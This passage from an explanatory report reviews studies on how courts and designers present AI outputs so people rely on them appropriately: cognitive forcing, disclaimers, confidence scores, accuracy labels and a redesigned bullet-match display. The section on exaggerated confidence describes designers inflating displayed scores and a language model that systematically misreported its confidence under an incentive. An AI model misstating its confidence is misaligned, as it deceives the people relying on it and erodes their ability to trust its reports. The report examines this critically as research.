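The main difficulty, which Furman's report points to, is that the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A party that wanted to use a program's result might have to call someone who can explain the program, which is close to what the redraft of Rule 707 would ordinarily require. The hearsay approach seems to suit a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime. For a bullet-matching program, it is less clear that sorting statements by hearsay exceptions would do better than asking directly, as courts do under Rule 702, whether the method works.

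### Admitting a result and presenting it

Rules that exclude unreliable methods can improve verdicts without making jurors more discerning. If prosecutors offered 100 results from a program that is right 95% of the time and 100 from one that is right 60% of the time, jurors who believed every result would be right in 155 of 200 cases, or about 78%. If judges excluded the second program, the same jurors would be right 95% of the time. They would still believe the first program's five errors, which a judge would not catch by finding the program generally reliable.

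The rules also leave open most of the choices that earlier experiments tested. If a judge admitted the bullet-matching program from Rogers and Vanderplas's study under the redraft, the text would not specify whether jurors heard a score of 0.989, a likelihood ratio or a phrase such as "strong support", or whether they saw a chart. Judges can still control such details case by case, as they did for firearms examiners, but Garrett, Scurich and Crozier found that most of the cautious wording they tested had no effect on verdicts.

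## Output designs that aim at matched deference

After a court admits a result or a company releases a product, someone still has to decide what people will see. The right design depends on how the machine compares with its users. Matched deference means nearly always following a machine that is much better than its users, but when the two tend to fail on different cases, the display should help users choose between the machine's conclusion and their own.

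*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with a machine scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone. The team scored 0.46 above the person when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 below the machine when the machine was better.

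One research group used the same interface to test people, an AI and the two as a team on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so the team did worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%, so the team did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People and the AI may also have confused different birds, in which case there would be more to gain from combining their judgments. Across the experiments, adding confidence scores or explanations made no significant difference.

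In an October 2026 update covering newer research on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which could happen if they made people follow a strong AI more often.

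Most warnings about over-reliance come from experiments in which the AI was right only 50% to 75% of the time, so they need restating for stronger systems. If a person is right on 65% of yes/no questions and the machine's errors are independent of theirs, a machine with 70% accuracy is right in 56% of their disagreements, while one with 95% accuracy is right in 91%. If a warning then makes the person reject advice 10 percentage points more often, whether or not the advice is correct, they get about 5 fewer answers right per 1,000 questions with the weaker machine and 30 fewer with the stronger one.

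### Answering first and waiting

Designers can make people think for themselves by holding back the machine's answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of it in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for the advice, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

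When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with immediate advice and 48% of the time with a forcing design. Their accuracy in these cases rose from 8% to 27%, though people without AI reached 49%. But accuracy over all the questions was almost the same, 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing, so participants must have done worse with forcing when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from roughly 72% to 67%.

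Forcing made people more selective, raising sensitivity from about 8 points to 19, but it didn't produce many more correct answers because good advice was three times as common as bad. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in the experiment. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so the less protective design could easily score higher in a satisfaction survey.

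One way to reduce the burden of interruptions is to interrupt people only when they seem likely to accept advice uncritically. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked lay participants to answer 30 science questions with a simulated AI and to rate their trust in it out of 10 after each one. When the last rating was above 8, a ten-second pause after the advice appeared reduced over-reliance. When it was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not make people more willing to accept good advice. Participants had already given their own answer by then, so they had little to do while they waited.

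Srinivasan and Thomason also tried showing arguments against the AI's answer when trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low. Both improved decisions at those moments, but worked less well when participants saw the arguments on every question. This design would be hard to copy in a real product, because the researchers could not infer participants' trust accurately from their behaviour and had to keep asking. High trust can also be appropriate. A trust rating of 9 is too high for an AI that is right 71% of the time, as the study's AI was when its confidence was well calibrated, but would suit one that is right 95% of the time, where the pause would mostly waste time.

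### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Chatbot designers can also change the text of the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two hard law-school logic questions and estimate the contents of a jar of chickpeas and a jar of jellybeans. Participants answered alone, then saw advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

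One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group saw the reasoning without the answer, which they had to work out themselves.

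The table shows how often people answering the logic questions adopted advice that differed from their first answer. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, show how often people would decide correctly, by adopting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, if the advice were right in 50% or 90% of disagreements.

| Version | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | Correct decisions, advice right in half | Correct decisions, advice right in nine tenths |
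|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting words and withholding the answer both made people significantly less likely to adopt wrong advice. Both also seem to have reduced the use of right advice, though those drops were not significant on their own. Either change would help slightly with a weak AI but do harm with a strong one that is right 90% of the time. With the strong AI, people in every group would do much better to follow all the advice.

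Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance. This is surprising because the disclaimer was identical on right and wrong advice. Perhaps it prompted people to check the reasoning, as occasional hedges may have done in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. But the result (p = 0.04) comes from two questions, and Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests. In the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the balance. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is always there.

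The other two designs had further drawbacks. In the jar task, withholding the final figure reduced the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It may also have marked the wrong words, because a model can give a word a low probability when several phrasings would do equally well, even if its uncertainty is not about the fact. Links to sources at least give a doubtful reader something to check.

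### Learning what a score means

People who use the same machine repeatedly can learn how to read its confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 participants in *Learning to Trust*. An AI judged which colour of moving dot was most numerous, and participants then said whether it was right. The colours were equally numerous, so only the AI's confidence score could help them decide. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

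| AI's confidence scores | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. They had learned to treat a middling score as a bad sign without rejecting everything the AI said. In the earlier city-photograph experiment, a verbal explanation and feedback on ten practice photographs had not been enough to teach people this.

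In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants shown reversed scores were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. A statistical model of the choices of those who did not adapt suggests that they stopped paying attention to the score instead of learning to read it backwards. Few real systems would have reversed scores, but the result shows how strongly people expect a high score to mean a right answer.

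The task was easier to learn than most real ones. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge could have reached 97% accuracy, and participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. This kind of training could suit an app that identifies plants or forecasts rain, where people soon find out what was true, but not a jury trial.

### Comparing the machine with the user

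A confidence score of 70% is a reason to follow the machine only if the user is less than 70% likely to be right. Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a system that estimates both the machine's and the user's chances of being right in each case. Participants first judged the incomes of 20 people from facts such as age and occupation. The system inferred rules from their decisions, and participants could correct the rules. To estimate a participant's chance of being right about a new person, the system found ten similar people whose incomes it knew and counted how often the participant's rules would have given the right answer.

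The experiment had 289 participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw estimates of how likely the participant and the AI were to be right, side by side. In a second group, participants gave their own answer first when they were predicted to do better, and saw the AI's answer immediately when the AI was predicted to do better. A third group always saw an explanation, but saw the AI's answer only when the AI was likely to do better.

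| Design | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates side by side | 75.8% |
| Order of answers adapted to the estimates | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden when the person was likely to do better | 75.4% |

Only the group with the adapted order did significantly better than the group that saw the AI's confidence alone (p = 0.027). The other two groups' results were close to significance (both p = 0.078). The improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers without accepting significantly fewer right ones, so it looks like a gain in sensitivity.

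The estimates were rough. In a separate test, when only the person or only the AI was correct, the estimates correctly indicated which one was right in 76% of cases, compared with 67% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone. A quarter of the people who saw the two estimates said they ignored them, and almost as many doubted that a program could judge their ability. One thought it was "just a guess". Participants also found this display more complex than an ordinary confidence score.

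The main obstacle is that the system needs a record of the user's past decisions. An employer could collect one, but a court or a public website usually could not. A simpler version might show how often untrained people and the machine are each right on similar cases. This would be less informative than a personal estimate for users who are unusually good or bad at the task, and Ma and colleagues did not test it.

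### Publishing tested accuracy

Developers can also publish how accurate a system was in testing. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which 330 people made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each one, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system, but a third of the bad systems also had a high score, as a real product might if it did well on a benchmark but failed elsewhere.

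The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they changed which systems people chose. When three of the ten systems were bad, the share of delegated decisions that went to a bad system fell from 32% without labels to 6% with them. When nine were bad, the share fell only from 92% to 85%, because most of the high-scoring systems were bad too.

Another 30 people also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They almost always chose it when they delegated, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned nearly a fifth less than they would have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this under-reliance.

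An accuracy figure helps people choose a system, but not decide which of its answers to trust, because it is the same for all of them. It can also mislead if the test cases were easier than the user's own. To be useful, the figure would need to come with a description of the test cases and people's accuracy on them, since someone who thinks they would score 95% is unlikely to be swayed by a system's 90%.

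### Confidence exaggerated on purpose

If people under-rely on good advice, a designer could make the machine sound surer than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with a formula:

displayed log-odds = *a* × real log-odds + *b*

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the answer is right. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the display shows the real confidence. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, a real confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and no displayed score is below 73%. To choose *a* and *b*, the researchers built a statistical model of how people respond to advice (whether they change their answers, and by how much) and looked for the values that led to the best final answers in simulation.

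They then tested the exaggerated scores on four tasks, with 50 Americans in each. Exaggeration improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks, and it helped most where the advice was best. When they repeated two of the tasks in the UK, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for dating paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time, and by 1.7 points for recognising cities, where it was right 87% of the time.

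This looks like a general increase in reliance that happened to help. In earlier data on the paintings, people had scored 64% alone and 76% after seeing ordinary advice, so they were missing much of its benefit. The same exaggeration would do harm if the machine were less accurate than its users.

The stronger objection is that exaggerated scores deceive people. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and say that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. The deception may also stop working, since the dot experiment suggests that people who get feedback learn to discount inflated scores. It can also make people overconfident in themselves. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence shifted towards the AI's, often rising further above their real accuracy, and that people with poorly calibrated confidence made worse decisions with the AI.

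A user who knows the formula can reverse it, but other distortions lose information permanently because different levels of real confidence can lead to the same report. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studied a current language model that had an incentive to misreport its confidence. The model distorted its reports in nearly every situation, always in the same direction, which eliminated most of the possible gains from delegating to it. Even a sophisticated user could not have recovered most of the loss. A company that profits when people follow its product's advice has a similar incentive, so permission to exaggerate for the user's good would be hard to police.

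*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a milder adjustment, which corrects for how people perceive probabilities. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the formula used in the paper, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%, so a system should display 90% to convey 79%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, with a total of 325 people, calibrating the model alone made little difference to decisions. Adding the adjustment made decisions follow the predictions more closely, though people did not say they trusted the system more.

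Nizri and colleagues found that people followed the predictions more closely, but did not report whether they made better choices. The displayed number is also false if read literally. Showing the unaltered probability as a count, such as 8 cases in 10, is a safer way to make it easier to understand.

### Redesigning a bullet match

These results can guide the redesign of an output such as the match score of 0.989 in Rogers and Vanderplas's mock trial. The table replaces that score with seven lines of text, in which the figures are invented. "Tested" means researchers have tried something similar on mock jurors or other lay people judging evidence. "Inferred" means evidence from other tasks supports the choice, and "untested" means only reasoning supports it.

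| Line | What jurors would see | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The examiner recorded a conclusion before seeing the program's result. | Inferred |
| 2 | A computer program compared the marks on the two bullets. | Inferred |
| 3 | Of 10,000 pairs of bullets from the same gun, 900 would score about the same as this pair. Of 10,000 pairs from different guns of this model, 30 would. | Tested in similar forms, with no clear winner; the combined error figure is untested |
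| 4 | A score like this is 30 times as common when one gun fired both bullets. | Tested, with weak results |
| 5 | If the other evidence gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that one gun fired both, this result raises it to about 3%. If it gives a 1 in 10 chance, this result raises it to about 77%. | Untested |
| 6 | The crime-scene bullet is damaged. The figures above already allow for this. | Inferred |
| 7 | The result does not show who fired the gun. | Untested |

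Line 1 applies the answer-first design to the examiner who testifies. Jurors could compare two faces before hearing a program's conclusion, but they can't usefully compare the scratches on bullets. The examiner can, but the judgment is independent only if it is made before seeing the program's result. That result might sway the examiner, as the order of a computer's list swayed fingerprint examiners. If the examiner's conclusion differs from the program's, jurors should hear both.

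Line 2 uses a plain label, because "AI" could make some jurors think of a chatbot.

Line 3 replaces the score with counts, which give jurors what they need to judge how strong the evidence is. The counts cover only guns of the same model, to avoid overstating that strength.

The 30 pairs from different guns include 20 whose marks really are that similar and an estimated 10 that would result from laboratory mistakes, such as swapped bullets. Without the mistakes, the ratio in line 4 would be 45. Jurors given a single figure that includes both sources of error don't have to combine a ratio with a separate error rate, which they seemed not to do in the earlier fingerprint experiment. Nobody seems to have tested such a figure.

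Line 4 gives the likelihood ratio in a short sentence because a longer explanation did little to help the people Thompson, Grady and Morrison tested. Line 5 shows the arithmetic for two starting points instead, which may also discourage the prosecutor's fallacy. A judge might object that this line encourages jurors to put a number on the rest of the evidence, and some jurors might pick whichever example suits the verdict they already prefer.

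Line 6 would appear only when something about the case makes the program less reliable. The best support for it comes from the experiment on New York flats, where a warning about an unusual layout worked. The line's second sentence matters because people who learn of a defect may discount the result twice.

Line 7 may be unnecessary, since the jurors in the mock trial already separated the source of the bullet from the defendant's guilt. But it takes only a few seconds and guards against a serious mistake.

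The redesign omits a photograph of the gun and a general disclaimer because both would be the same whether the match was right or wrong. The raw score and the grid behind it would go to experts on both sides, who can check them. The redesign also reports the likelihood ratio without inflating it. Jurors tend to underrate these ratios, so reporting 300 when the ratio is 30 might bring the average juror closer to the right answer. But it would be false testimony and would most mislead the jurors who accepted the stated number.
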